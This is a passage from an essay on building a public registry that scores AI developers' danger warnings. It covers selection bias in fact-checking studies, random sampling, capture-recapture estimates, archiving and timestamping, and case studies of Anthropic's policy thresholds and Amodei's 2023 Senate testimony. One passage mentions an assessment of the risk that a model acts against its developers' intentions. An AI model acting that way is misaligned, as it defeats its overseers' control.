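Journalists have checked large numbers of politicians' statements for nearly two decades, and academics have argued for much of that time about how journalists choose which statements to check. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have occurred. They also argued that the way fact-checkers select statements could not withstand scientific scrutiny. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken their own examples from several outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and so had repeated the selection effects they criticised. She also found some of their criticisms anecdotal.

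That criticism is fair, and a useful warning to anyone who writes about cherry-picking, but it does not show that fact-checkers choose claims well. Amazeen's positive evidence was a study in which fact-checkers largely agreed with one another. Figures in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* give an idea of how closely they agree. Three organisations examined campaign advertisements, and when two or more checked the same claim, they reached similar conclusions 98% to 100% of the time in 2008 (53 claims) and 95% to 100% in 2012 (97 claims).

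Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement could as easily come from shared political bias as from shared access to the truth. He is right that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, although shared bias is a poor explanation for agreement about simple matters of record. A more basic limitation for a registry is that these percentages cover only claims that at least two organisations chose to check, so they can't be used to study how organisations choose claims. That requires measuring how much the organisations' lists of checked claims overlap.

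Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, did so with PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker. A preliminary version of her study, described by Poynter (2017), covered presidential and vice-presidential candidates from January 2014 to the 2016 election. PolitiFact had published 1,135 checks and the Fact Checker 240, but only 71 dealt with the same or comparable claims. In the version Lim published in 2018, about 10% of the statements had been checked by both organisations.

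Lim's preliminary version also reported that the two organisations had given opposite ratings to 14 of 70 shared statements, which led to some gleeful headlines. Lim had cut each rating scale in half and counted neighbouring ratings on either side of the cut as opposites. Poynter pointed out that neither organisation had rated a claim true when the other rated it false.

Two larger comparisons followed. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) used software to match articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, which checks rumours of all kinds. Markowitz and colleagues took 513 of Trump's statements as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and looked for them in the Post's database of 30,573, which came from a daily tally that tried to cover everything he said.

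| Comparison | First list | Second list | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim, as Poynter reported | PolitiFact, 1,135 | Fact Checker, 240 | 71, or 30% of the shorter list |
| *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* | Snopes, 11,639 | PolitiFact, 10,710 | 749 of Snopes's claims, or 6% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | The Post's database, 30,573 | PolitiFact, 513 | 77% of the shorter list |

Overlap is small when both organisations pick what interests them and much larger when one tries to record everything. Even the daily tally lacked 23% of the statements PolitiFact chose. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement about whether a statement was false, because the database left out anything the Post's staff accepted. Still, a registry with a smaller staff is unlikely to do better.

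The comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact comes closest to showing the formula at work on real data. The two organisations gave different ratings to 228 of the 749 shared claims, but nearly all of these differences came from mismatched scales, a different emphasis, or claims that were similar without being identical. Only one was a real contradiction. Yet Snopes rated 29% of all the claims it checked as true or mostly true, and PolitiFact rated only 11% that way. The organisations almost never contradict each other, so most of the gap must come from what they choose to check. (Snopes also uses some labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as "scam" and "satire", which makes the two percentages slightly harder to compare.)

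When PolitiFact compared the records of Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016, it reminded readers that the rankings covered only statements it had checked.

### A random sample of pundits

In 2011 five students at Hamilton College used a different method. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues) tested predictions that American politicians and commentators had made between September 2007 and December 2008. The students made one list of the ten most widely read liberal newspaper columnists, the ten most widely read conservative ones and two independents, and another of 36 people who had appeared at least five times on three Sunday television programmes. Two people were on both lists, which left 56 names, and a random number generator assigned five to each student. The students later added a 26th person, the columnist George Will, by hand because he was so prominent.

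The students read all of each person's television appearances, or 20 chosen at random if there were more, and 20 randomly chosen columns by each columnist. They used a dictionary of predictive words to find predictions. Two students coded each person independently, then agreed on a final list. They discarded untestable predictions and conditional ones whose condition had not been met. This left 472 predictions, according to Hamilton College.

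Six of the 26 people did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 had inconclusive results. The college's press release gives nine, two and 14, which add up to only 25, so the paper's figures are safer to quote.

Because the columns were drawn at random, a student's opinion of a columnist could not influence which columns she read. A registry of danger claims could use the same method almost unchanged. The weaknesses are mostly in the sampling frame, which covered only 16 months and included the 2008 election. The Democrats won, and Ed Rendell, a Democratic governor, got 15 of his 20 predictions right partly by backing his own side. More liberal speakers still did better after the students removed predictions about the November election, but the students were reluctant to generalise beyond that period. A registry covering only the second half of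 2026 would have a similar problem, since so many of its claims would come from the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

The students also replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions. This was sensible for scoring individuals, but it removed the most cautious people from the sample. The equivalent in a registry would be to drop developers who seldom warn of danger.

### Collecting in six steps

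Before searching, the compilers write down a sampling frame that states which developers, kinds of document and dates they will cover. For choosing developers, an outside criterion, such as California's definition of a large frontier developer, is better than a list of names that came to mind. Whole calendar years are a good choice for the dates, because a period that begins or ends with a famous incident has been selected for its outcome. A developer that meets the criterion but issued no warnings still gets a row in the results, with a count of zero.

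They then read everything in the frame or a random sample of it. If the frame holds 3,000 documents and they have time for 600, they number the documents in date order, draw 600 with a random number generator, and publish the generator's starting value so that others can repeat the draw. Drawing separately for each developer keeps a prolific company from dominating the sample, but the sample then needs weights. If it includes 200 of one developer's 2,000 documents, each claim found in them counts as ten when estimating that company's total.

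A random sample also has errors, but they shrink as the sample grows. With 100 judged claims and a hit rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if many of the claims come from the same few documents. With 400 claims it is about 5 points. The hit rate from the critic's list in the first example was 28 points too low, and collecting more claims the same way would not have reduced that error.

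Some material, such as hundreds of hours of podcasts, is too long to read in full, so the compilers need search terms. They fix the terms in advance and choose words for danger ("catastrophic", "misuse", "cannot rule out") rather than the names of events, because a search for "Hugging Face" would mostly return claims that the attack had already vindicated. They can test the terms by reading 100 transcripts in full. If they find 20 danger claims and the search finds 15 of them, it misses about a quarter, and the compilers should check what the 5 missed claims have in common.

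The Hamilton students built their dictionary as they worked. They added most of the new words while coding the first two people, and later dropped "would", which speakers rarely used to make predictions. Registry compilers could build their list of search terms on a trial batch of documents and then freeze it. If they have to add a term later, they would need to rerun the whole search so that every document is searched for the same terms.

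The fourth step is to log every statement the compilers considered and rejected, with the reason. A few lines of the log might look like this, again using the fictional Larkmoor AI.

| Statement considered | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| Larkmoor's chief executive says AI will transform every hospital | Asserts no harm |
| An engineer warns of hospital break-ins a year after leaving Larkmoor | Speaker no longer inside a developer |
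| The chief scientist repeats her hospital warning on a podcast | Repeat, added to the existing entry |
| A leaked memo predicts break-ins within months | Not a public statement, moved to the appendix |

The log is tedious to keep, but it is the only record from which anyone can estimate a and b. Suppose the compilers accept 80 claims and reject 40 borderline ones as too vague, and an outsider later manages to judge all 120. Of the accepted claims, 32 came true, a hit rate of 40%. Of the rejected claims, 28 came true. Without the filter, the registry would have held 60 true claims and 60 false ones, a hit rate of 50%. The compilers listed 32 of the true claims (a = 0.53) and 48 of the false ones (b = 0.8). They may not have meant to favour failures, and perhaps the accurate speakers were just vaguer.

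Publishing the log lets outsiders do this kind of check, dispute a particular rejection, or recalculate the results under a different rule. It is best to publish while most outcomes are still open, when neither the compilers nor their critics know which rejections will matter. Keenable at least warns readers that "all" means everything its own research found and kept, but they can't see what it found and left out.

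Finally, the compilers invite entries both from people who think developers exaggerate and from people who think they play things down. The two sides' biases may or may not cancel out. If the critic and the company in the first example pooled their lists, and each had picked claims independently of the other, true and false claims would both have a 55% chance of appearing. The pooled list would then show the correct 40%, but only because their biases are exact mirror images. If the company were half as diligent, listing a quarter of the true claims and a twentieth of the false ones, the pooled list would show 29%.

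Nominated claims are therefore better used as a test of the search. Each one must meet the same inclusion rule as any other claim. If a nominated claim lies within the frame and the compilers missed it, they add it, mark it as nominated, and publish the hit rate with and without such entries. If it lies outside the frame, they can hold it for the next edition.

### Estimating what the search missed

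Compilers can estimate how many claims they missed by having two people search the same frame without seeing each other's results. Suppose one finds 60 claims and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The first search found 30 of the 50 claims in the second, which suggests that it catches 60% of all the claims in the frame. The total should therefore be about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. Together the two people found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different claims, so they both missed about 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

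Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the first catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch carries marks.

The compilers need a rule for when two people have found the same claim. Markowitz and colleagues required a few identical words, dates no more than three days apart and the same topic. A rule that is too strict makes the overlap look small and the estimate too high, and one that is too loose does the reverse. In the comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact, the software paired a claim that five people died in the 2021 Capitol riot with a claim that only one did.

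The estimate also assumes that every claim is equally easy to find, which is never true. Both searchers will find the famous claims, which inflates the overlap and makes each search look more thorough than it was. Suppose 25 claims are so well known that both searchers are sure to find them. The other 35 claims in the first search and 25 in the second come from a pool of 175 obscure ones, and 5 of the obscure claims turn up in both searches. The counts are still 60, 50 and 30, so the formula still gives 100, but the real total is 200, and 120 claims are missing instead of 20.

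Splitting the claims into groups and estimating each group separately gives a better answer. For the obscure claims alone, 35 × 25 ÷ 5 gives the correct 175, and adding the 25 famous ones makes 200. The compilers don't know in advance which claims are obscure, but they can divide them by whether any newspaper reported them. An overlap of 5 is also too small for a reliable estimate. With 4 claims in common, the same calculation gives about 219, and with 6, about 146.

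The method also works on Lim's preliminary figures. PolitiFact made 1,135 checks and the Fact Checker made 240, with 71 in common. This implies that the candidates made about 3,800 checkable statements and that the two organisations covered about a third of them. The real number of checkable statements was almost certainly higher, since both organisations were looking for newsworthy ones.

Once the claims have come due, the compilers can check for bias by running the estimate separately for those that came true and those that failed. Suppose that 36 of the 80 claims in the first example came true. The two people found 30 and 24 of these, with 18 in common, which implies about 40 true claims in all. They found 30 and 26 of the failed claims, with 12 in common, which implies about 65. The hit rate on the list is 36 out of 80, or 45%, but the estimate for the whole frame is 40 out of 105, or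 38%, because the search missed a larger share of the failures than of the successes. The correction is rough. If the two people had found 9 failed claims in common instead of 12, the estimate would have been 32%.

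## Archiving, dating and freezing the entries

The compilers need to be able to prove, years later, that the speaker published the quoted words on the recorded date, and that the compilers wrote the entry and its test before anyone could know the outcome. A developer unhappy with a verdict may say that the quotation is wrong, and a critic may say that the compilers adjusted the test afterwards. Neither has any reason to trust the compilers' word, so third parties should hold as much of the evidence as possible.

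### How much disappears

In 2024 the Pew Research Center checked nearly a million web pages that had been online at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of them were no longer accessible, including 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. About two-thirds of the missing pages belonged to websites that still worked. A registry is also more likely to lose individual pages than whole websites, since OpenAI's website, for example, will probably outlast many of its pages.

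Pew counted only pages that had disappeared, not pages whose wording had changed, so its figures understate the problem for a registry, which depends on exact wording.

Pew also followed almost five million posts on Twitter, now X, in the spring of 2023. Within a few months, about 18% were no longer public, and half of those had disappeared within six days. Often the whole account had closed or become private, so a missing post doesn't necessarily mean that its author regretted it. If posts by developers' employees disappear at the same rate, a compiler who looks for 40 of them a few months after they were posted will find about 33.

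Web archives are also losing access to some sites. In August 2025 Reddit said it would restrict the Internet Archive, the non-profit behind the Wayback Machine, because AI companies were taking Reddit's content from the archived copies. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that The New York Times was blocking the Archive's page-saving crawlers. It also counted 241 news sites that told at least one of these crawlers to stay away, but a single newspaper company owned 87% of them, so the count is weak evidence about the press in general. The blocks mainly affect interviews and second-hand entries.

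### Capturing and dating the words

The compiler saves each source on the day she finds it, in two archives run by different organisations in case one fails. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves most public pages on request and includes the capture time, to the second, in the copy's address. Perma.cc, which Harvard Law School's library set up to keep links in legal writing working, is another option. A cyberattack took the Internet Archive offline for several days in October 2024. In February 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia decided to stop linking to a third service, archive.today, partly because they had found evidence that its operator had altered saved pages.

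She then opens both copies, because a saved page may contain only a login screen. Saving a page that links to a system card doesn't necessarily save the card, which is usually a separate PDF. She also keeps her own copy of every file. For spoken claims, she keeps the recording, the transcript and the minute the claim occurs, because an automatic transcript can drop a "not".

The date printed on a page is the publisher's statement of when it appeared, and it can be wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, TIME published an article about it early, took it down and later restored it. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, the restored article carried a time of 6:45 a.m. Pacific but did not return until 9:45, probably because of a time zone mix-up. Few entries will depend on a three-hour difference,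 but the same mistake near midnight can change the date.

A capture proves that the words were online by a certain time, but not when they first appeared. Several captures can narrow this down. If an archive saved the page without the sentence on 3 March and with it on 5 March, the publisher added the sentence between those captures. The compiler can date posts on X more exactly, because each post's ID number encodes the time of posting to the millisecond. The compiler can still read the time from this number after the author deletes the post.

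### Hashes and timestamps

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters, calculated from a file, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The most common method, SHA-256, turns any file, whether one sentence or a two-hour video, into 64 characters. The sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a string that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop gives a very different string, which begins ef537f25. Anyone who has the same file gets the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it.

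Suppose the compiler of the Larkmoor entry calculates its hash in April 2027. If the file still has the same hash in May 2029, nobody has altered the entry in the meantime. But sceptics have only her word that she calculated it in 2027, so she needs an outside party to record the time.

One method uses RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The compiler sends the file's hash, but not the file, to a timestamping authority, a company or public body that adds the time and digitally signs the hash and time together. Anyone can check the signature later. But the authority could backdate a signature or lose control of its signing key.

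OpenTimestamps, a free service, instead uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers. It takes hashes submitted by many people, joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains, which it writes into the ledger. Each user keeps the few neighbouring hashes needed to repeat the calculation for their own file, which takes about ten steps for 1,000 submissions. Changing an old record would require redoing an enormous amount of computing. The recorded time can be wrong by an hour or two, which is harmless when the deadline is months away. Both methods cost little or nothing, so the compiler can use both.

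A timestamp doesn't show that a file is genuine, because a compiler could timestamp a forged page as easily as a real one. Her copy therefore has to match the ones in the outside archives. She could also write two entries for the same warning, one with an easy test and one with a hard test, timestamp both, and in 2029 reveal only the one that gave the verdict she wanted. To rule this out, she publishes each entry on the day she timestamps it.

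### The public log

The compilers list every later change in a public log, with the date, the old text, the new text and the reason. Each line also includes the hash of the line before it, so anyone who alters an old line has to recalculate the hash in every later line. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, does much the same automatically. The owner of a Git archive can still rewrite its whole history, so the compilers should also timestamp the latest hash, perhaps once a month.

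Developers' own logs vary in how much they preserve. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists former goals from the company's safety plans. For one goal, it gives the full original text, set on 19 February 2026, the target date of 1 January 2027, and the dates Anthropic completed the goal (6 October) and removed it from the current plans (19 October).

Anthropic's logs for individual documents contain less information. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assessed the risk that Claude Mythos Preview would act against its developers' intentions. Three days later, Anthropic reworded two sections to make clear that it meant risks from failures like those it had seen in that model, "not all future alignment risks". The changelog includes the reason for the edit but not the earlier wording, so a reader without a copy from the first three days could not tell whether the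 edit clarified the original claim or retreated from it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also changed within two days of its release on 9 June, because some figures had carried the wrong model's name. Since early corrections are common, the compiler should save each document again a week after publication and compare the two copies.

### Three documents about one threshold

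In November 2026, Anthropic made three statements in nine days about one capability threshold, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" that AI is progressing at double the usual rate, plausibly in large part because AI has automated some of the research.

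Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate the scale grows by a factor of 81, not 18, in one year. Anthropic compares this pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.

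Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus on 26 October and the first amendment on 2 November. The headline of ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) was about the third-quarter results, but according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic also wrote in the amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company added that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

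On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The second amendment came a day later and set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In that amendment Anthropic also said it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It deleted the sentence about not having designated any current model.

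Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible. The system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment describes how fast Anthropic expects its models to improve. The registry has to store them so that a reader sees both.

| | 2 November | 9 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | First amendment | Mythos 5.2 system card | Second amendment |
| Exact words | "may imminently meet" | "though this assessment is uncertain" | "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" |
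| What it describes | Anthropic's pace of progress | One model | Anthropic's pace of progress |
| Kind of claim | Undated forecast, not scored | None, because it denies a danger | Announcement that a threshold is met |
| Horizon | "imminently", no date | None | None |
| Policy version | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Link | Followed by the 10 November entry | Context for the 10 November entry | Follows the 2 November entry |

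The system card's sentence is not a danger claim, so the compiler saves it as a note and leaves it out of every count. Without the note, a reader could assume that the November announcement was about Mythos 5.2, since Anthropic had released that model the day before.

The two amendments get separate entries, as OpenAI's two statements about Astra do, and the later amendment doesn't make the earlier one true. The later claim is dated 10 November, even though an outside evaluator's assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

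In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The compiler enters the new wording separately because Anthropic was now admitting a failure it had previously described only as possible.

A compiler who relied on the press could have recorded an outdated position. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the first amendment, still gives the position that Anthropic dropped on 10 November. Company posts would not have helped either, because Zinner, writing on 12 November, had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

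The SEC's public database keeps each version of a filing under its own date and number, so the earlier wording remains available. If Anthropic had put the paragraph on an ordinary web page and edited it twice, visitors in December would see only the last version. The compiler should copy the wording from the SEC's database even if she first finds it in Zinner's newsletter, which credits a bot as co-author.

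The rule for securities filings keeps the November entries out of the headline count, though that may change if Anthropic repeats the claim elsewhere. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a 5 November statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy. If the report includes the determination, the compiler adds it as a company document and links it to the November entries.

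### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined two AI Safety Levels and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete reported the same day that the current policy did not define ASL-4, and that the company had dropped its promise without public scrutiny.

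A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". An October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant, and Anthropic's website offered past versions with descriptions of the major changes. Lovely first wrote that Anthropic had not flagged the removal in the version history. He later clarified that the change was not flagged on the main page but was described in a redline linked from that page, a PDF marking the differences between two versions.

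After publication, Anthropic also objected that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Another critic had accused the company of breaking its word, but withdrew the accusation and apologised on learning this. Lovely accepted that the thresholds existed but said the original promise had gone further. That promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level, and the new policy didn't include them in the same detail.

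Lovely's narrower complaint seems right, but the claim that ASL-4 had no definition was too strong. Critics and the company were partly arguing about different versions. The spokesperson pointed to October 2024, while the critic who later apologised had said the removal happened in the previous two months, when Anthropic made two further revisions. Anyone with a saved copy of each version could find the edit in a few minutes.

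The promise itself doesn't get an entry, because it asserts no danger. But entries for threshold claims have to name a policy version, and Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. The compilers should save every version of every developer's policy and use software to compare them, rather than rely on the developer's summary of what changed. GovAI's review of the February 2026 version called the update the most significant so far, and outside reviews like this can help the compilers decide which changes to read first.

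### What medicine learned about changing the test

Medical researchers had a similar problem. A drug trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and researchers who choose among them after seeing the results can usually find one that favours the drug. A 2001 paper on a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers presented the drug as effective. A reanalysis by Jureidini and colleagues in 2008 found that it had done no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the original plan. The researchers had also tested at least 19 others. Of the 27 outcomes, four favoured the drug, and the published paper emphasised them.

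In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and those already under way had until 13 September to register. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's register, rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

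Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes. For the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford compared the outcomes reported in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with those the researchers had specified in advance. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works, and 55% of their secondary ones. Researchers also added about five outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new. The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of them.

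These discrepancies don't prove that the researchers were hiding bad results, and some may have been careless. Editors at Annals of Internal Medicine, one of the five journals, objected that register entries are often incomplete or out of date and that a trial's full written plan is a better guide. Both sides agreed that the outcomes should be fixed in advance, but disagreed about which document fixed them. A registry of danger claims can avoid this dispute by keeping the test only in the frozen entry. COMPare found so many switched outcomes partly because few people had been looking for them, so the registry also needs someone to check, when a verdict comes out, that the judge used the frozen test.

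Freezing means that nobody changes the quotation, the dates or the test after the timestamp. The compilers can still add later sources, links, notes and a verdict. If they find a copying error, they correct it in the log and leave the old text visible. If they find that the test is unworkable before the outcome is known, they write a replacement entry, link it to the original and keep both visible. Once the outcome is known, they can't replace the test, and they count a claim with an unworkable test as one that nobody could judge.

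### Entries recorded too late

Archiving and timestamping prove less for claims whose deadlines passed before the registry began. An old capture in the Wayback Machine can still show that the speaker published the words before the outcome, but no timestamp can show that the compilers wrote the test before it. Anyone who writes a test now for Amodei's 2023 bioweapons warning knows roughly which wording would make the warning true and which would make it false.

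Backfilled entries are still worth having because they are the only record of the early years. When the compilers freeze one, they record the date and label it "backfilled", and they never upgrade that label. A claim that predates the registry but is still open can be prospective if nothing yet suggests how it will turn out. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, which falls due in 2030, is a difficult case because employment figures come out every month. If the compilers disagree about whether the outcome could have been guessed, they label the entry backfilled.

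The registry reports separate hit rates for backfilled and prospective claims. Suppose it has judged 50 backfilled claims, of which 30 came true, and 20 prospective ones, of which 6 did. The rates are 60% and 30%. Pooling them gives 36 out of 70, or 51%, which mostly reflects the backfilled claims, whose tests the compilers wrote knowing the outcomes. The headline should give only the prospective rate, though in the registry's first year there may be too few judged prospective claims to report one.

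The compilers can make backfilled entries somewhat more trustworthy by giving the quotation and its date to someone who doesn't know the outcome and asking that person to write the test. This could work for an obscure claim about a 2021 model, but for famous claims it would be hard to find anyone who doesn't already know the outcome.

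## Turning a claim into a question that can be settled

Freezing an entry stops anyone from changing its test, but it doesn't make a vague test clearer. If the Larkmoor compiler had frozen the words "AI harms hospitals by the end of 2028", two honest judges could still have disagreed about whether one van driver's break-in was enough. Resolution criteria, the detailed rules for settling a claim, prevent such arguments or at least move them to a time when nobody knows who will benefit. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, depend on the same kind of rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, traders have a rude word for someone who foresees an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality.

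### The five parts of a test

A test needs an event, a deadline, a source of evidence, a judge, and a rule for what happens if the source disappears.

The compiler describes the event precisely enough for a stranger to recognise it. A claim that AI can do something also needs a success rate. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a warning test for models that might survive on their own in the outside world. A user quoted the passage in the comments on *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds on one try in ten at every task has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of passing each one, so it would probably meet the threshold. Anthropic chose this rule because it wanted an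 early warning and reasoned that such a model would be easy to improve. A registry that copied the rule would mark "AI can do this" as true of a model that fails nine times out of ten.

The deadline consists of two dates, the last day the event can happen and the last day evidence of it can appear. Without the second date, a judge wouldn't know when to stop waiting for evidence. Larkmoor's entry had both dates.

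A late 2021 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, is a useful model for deciding whose statements can settle a claim. Russia already had troops in what most countries considered Ukrainian territory, so people could have argued about when an invasion began. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer would be yes if Russia, or two other members of the UN Security Council, stated that Russia had invaded. A compiler can use a similar rule but has to adapt it, because Russia had an interest in denying an invasion, while a developer has an interest in confirming its own warning. For danger claims, a safer rule is to require confirmation from two outside bodies, or from the developer and one outside body.

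The compiler also decides in advance how to treat a lack of reports. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions and later settle them. It gives the example of an American attack on Greenland, which everyone would hear about, so a lack of reports would show that it hadn't happened. This reasoning fails for obscure events. The agents wrongly settled a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list because they found no news of it. In the registry, a claim about a conspicuous event, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, can be marked false if there are no reports of it. But a company may know what its model can do for a year before any outsider does, so an unreported claim about a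 hidden capability should be recorded as one that nobody could judge.

On Manifold, whoever writes a question also settles it. When the site was new, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a dishonest user could bet on his own question and then settle it falsely. On Metaculus, the site's staff settle questions. A registry's compilers aren't betting on the outcome, but their opinions may bias them, so each entry should name two judges who didn't write it and a third to break ties.

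Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* is unusual in having a rule for what happens if its source disappears. Its creator tied the question to version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety levels and to Anthropic's own disclosures. If Anthropic adopted a policy of not disclosing this information, stopped developing new AI systems or ceased to operate, the question would end without a result after six months. This rule lets a developer avoid a result by no longer publishing. The registry should name a second source in advance and, if both fail, record who withdrew them.

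Some sources never had the information. An expert checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues' system had written, and three had to be discarded for lack of data. A government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the figures. Before freezing an entry, the compiler should open the source and confirm that it reports the kind of fact she needs.

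### What Amodei told the Senate

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023), given to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, describes a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm required expertise not available on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI systems of the day could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" in place.

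He based the extrapolation on a rough measure of an AI system's power: the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training methods. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the effectiveness of training methods was doubling every year. Together these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years, so the phrase "2-3 years" covers systems of very different power.

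His spoken version, as Fox News quoted it, was stronger. He said AI would fill in the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", and the quotation contains nothing about guardrails. A reporter can leave out a phrase, so a compiler would check the quotation against *Oversight of A.I.*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's official printed record of the hearing.

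The two wordings become two linked entries because a claim with a different condition gets its own entry. The spoken claim is easy to score, but the written one is harder because "appropriate" has the same defect as "necessary" in Amodei's 2026 essay. A compiler can still score most of the written claim by testing models with their safeguards switched off. The mitigations Amodei described were training a model to refuse harmful requests and detecting users who broke the rules. Both leave the knowledge in the model, so a test without them shows whether the missing pieces are there. The compiler should label this as her own interpretation. Keeping the knowledge out of a model during training would also be a guardrail, and for such a model her interpretation would differ from the written claim.

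### How a bet changed the claim

A Manifold user turned the testimony into a question, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*. The description repeats passages from press coverage of the spoken version, so it omits the guardrails condition. Some of the rules are well thought out. A private model that only its developer has tested can count, but an AI that supplies a high-level plan without the important details doesn't.

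The title, though, puts the deadline at the end of 2026, while the description has "within three years". Amodei's three years ended on 25 July 2026. If a model first showed the ability in October 2026, the question would resolve yes under the title even though the prediction in his testimony had missed its deadline. Five extra months is generous at the pace Amodei described, since the power of AI systems would grow two- to fourfold in that time.

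| Version | What AI has to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | "fill in all the missing pieces", if guardrails are lacking | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Spoken testimony | The same without the condition, enabling many more people to attack | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Title of the question | Provide an end-to-end plan for producing bioweapons | End of 2026 |
| Description of the question | Have enough knowledge to fill in the pieces, including details | "within three years" |
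| Creator's later comment | Show expert-level knowledge in rigorous experiments | Not stated |

The last row came from an objection by a trader called AdamK, who doubted that any company would announce such a capability. He expected at most a vague statement about a "concerning and extensive capacity" to help, and asked how the creator would settle the question then. The creator replied that such a vague announcement would not be enough. He would lean towards yes if a company reported rigorous experiments showing that its AI had expert-level knowledge of how to commit bioterrorism, which he thought was roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3 or OpenAI's High.

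The reply is honest about the difficulty, but it makes the test easier to pass, because a model could give the significant help that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold describes while leaving out several pieces of a full plan for a weapon. A trader who read only the title would think the question required a full plan, and might lose the bet because a system card reported that a model had met the ASL-3 threshold.

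The 64% chance of yes came from only 20 traders. Manifold's page showed the same price, number of traders and amount of play money bet in October 2025 as in an earlier copy. Apparently nobody had traded in between, so the 64% was an old estimate.

### A strict test and a loose test

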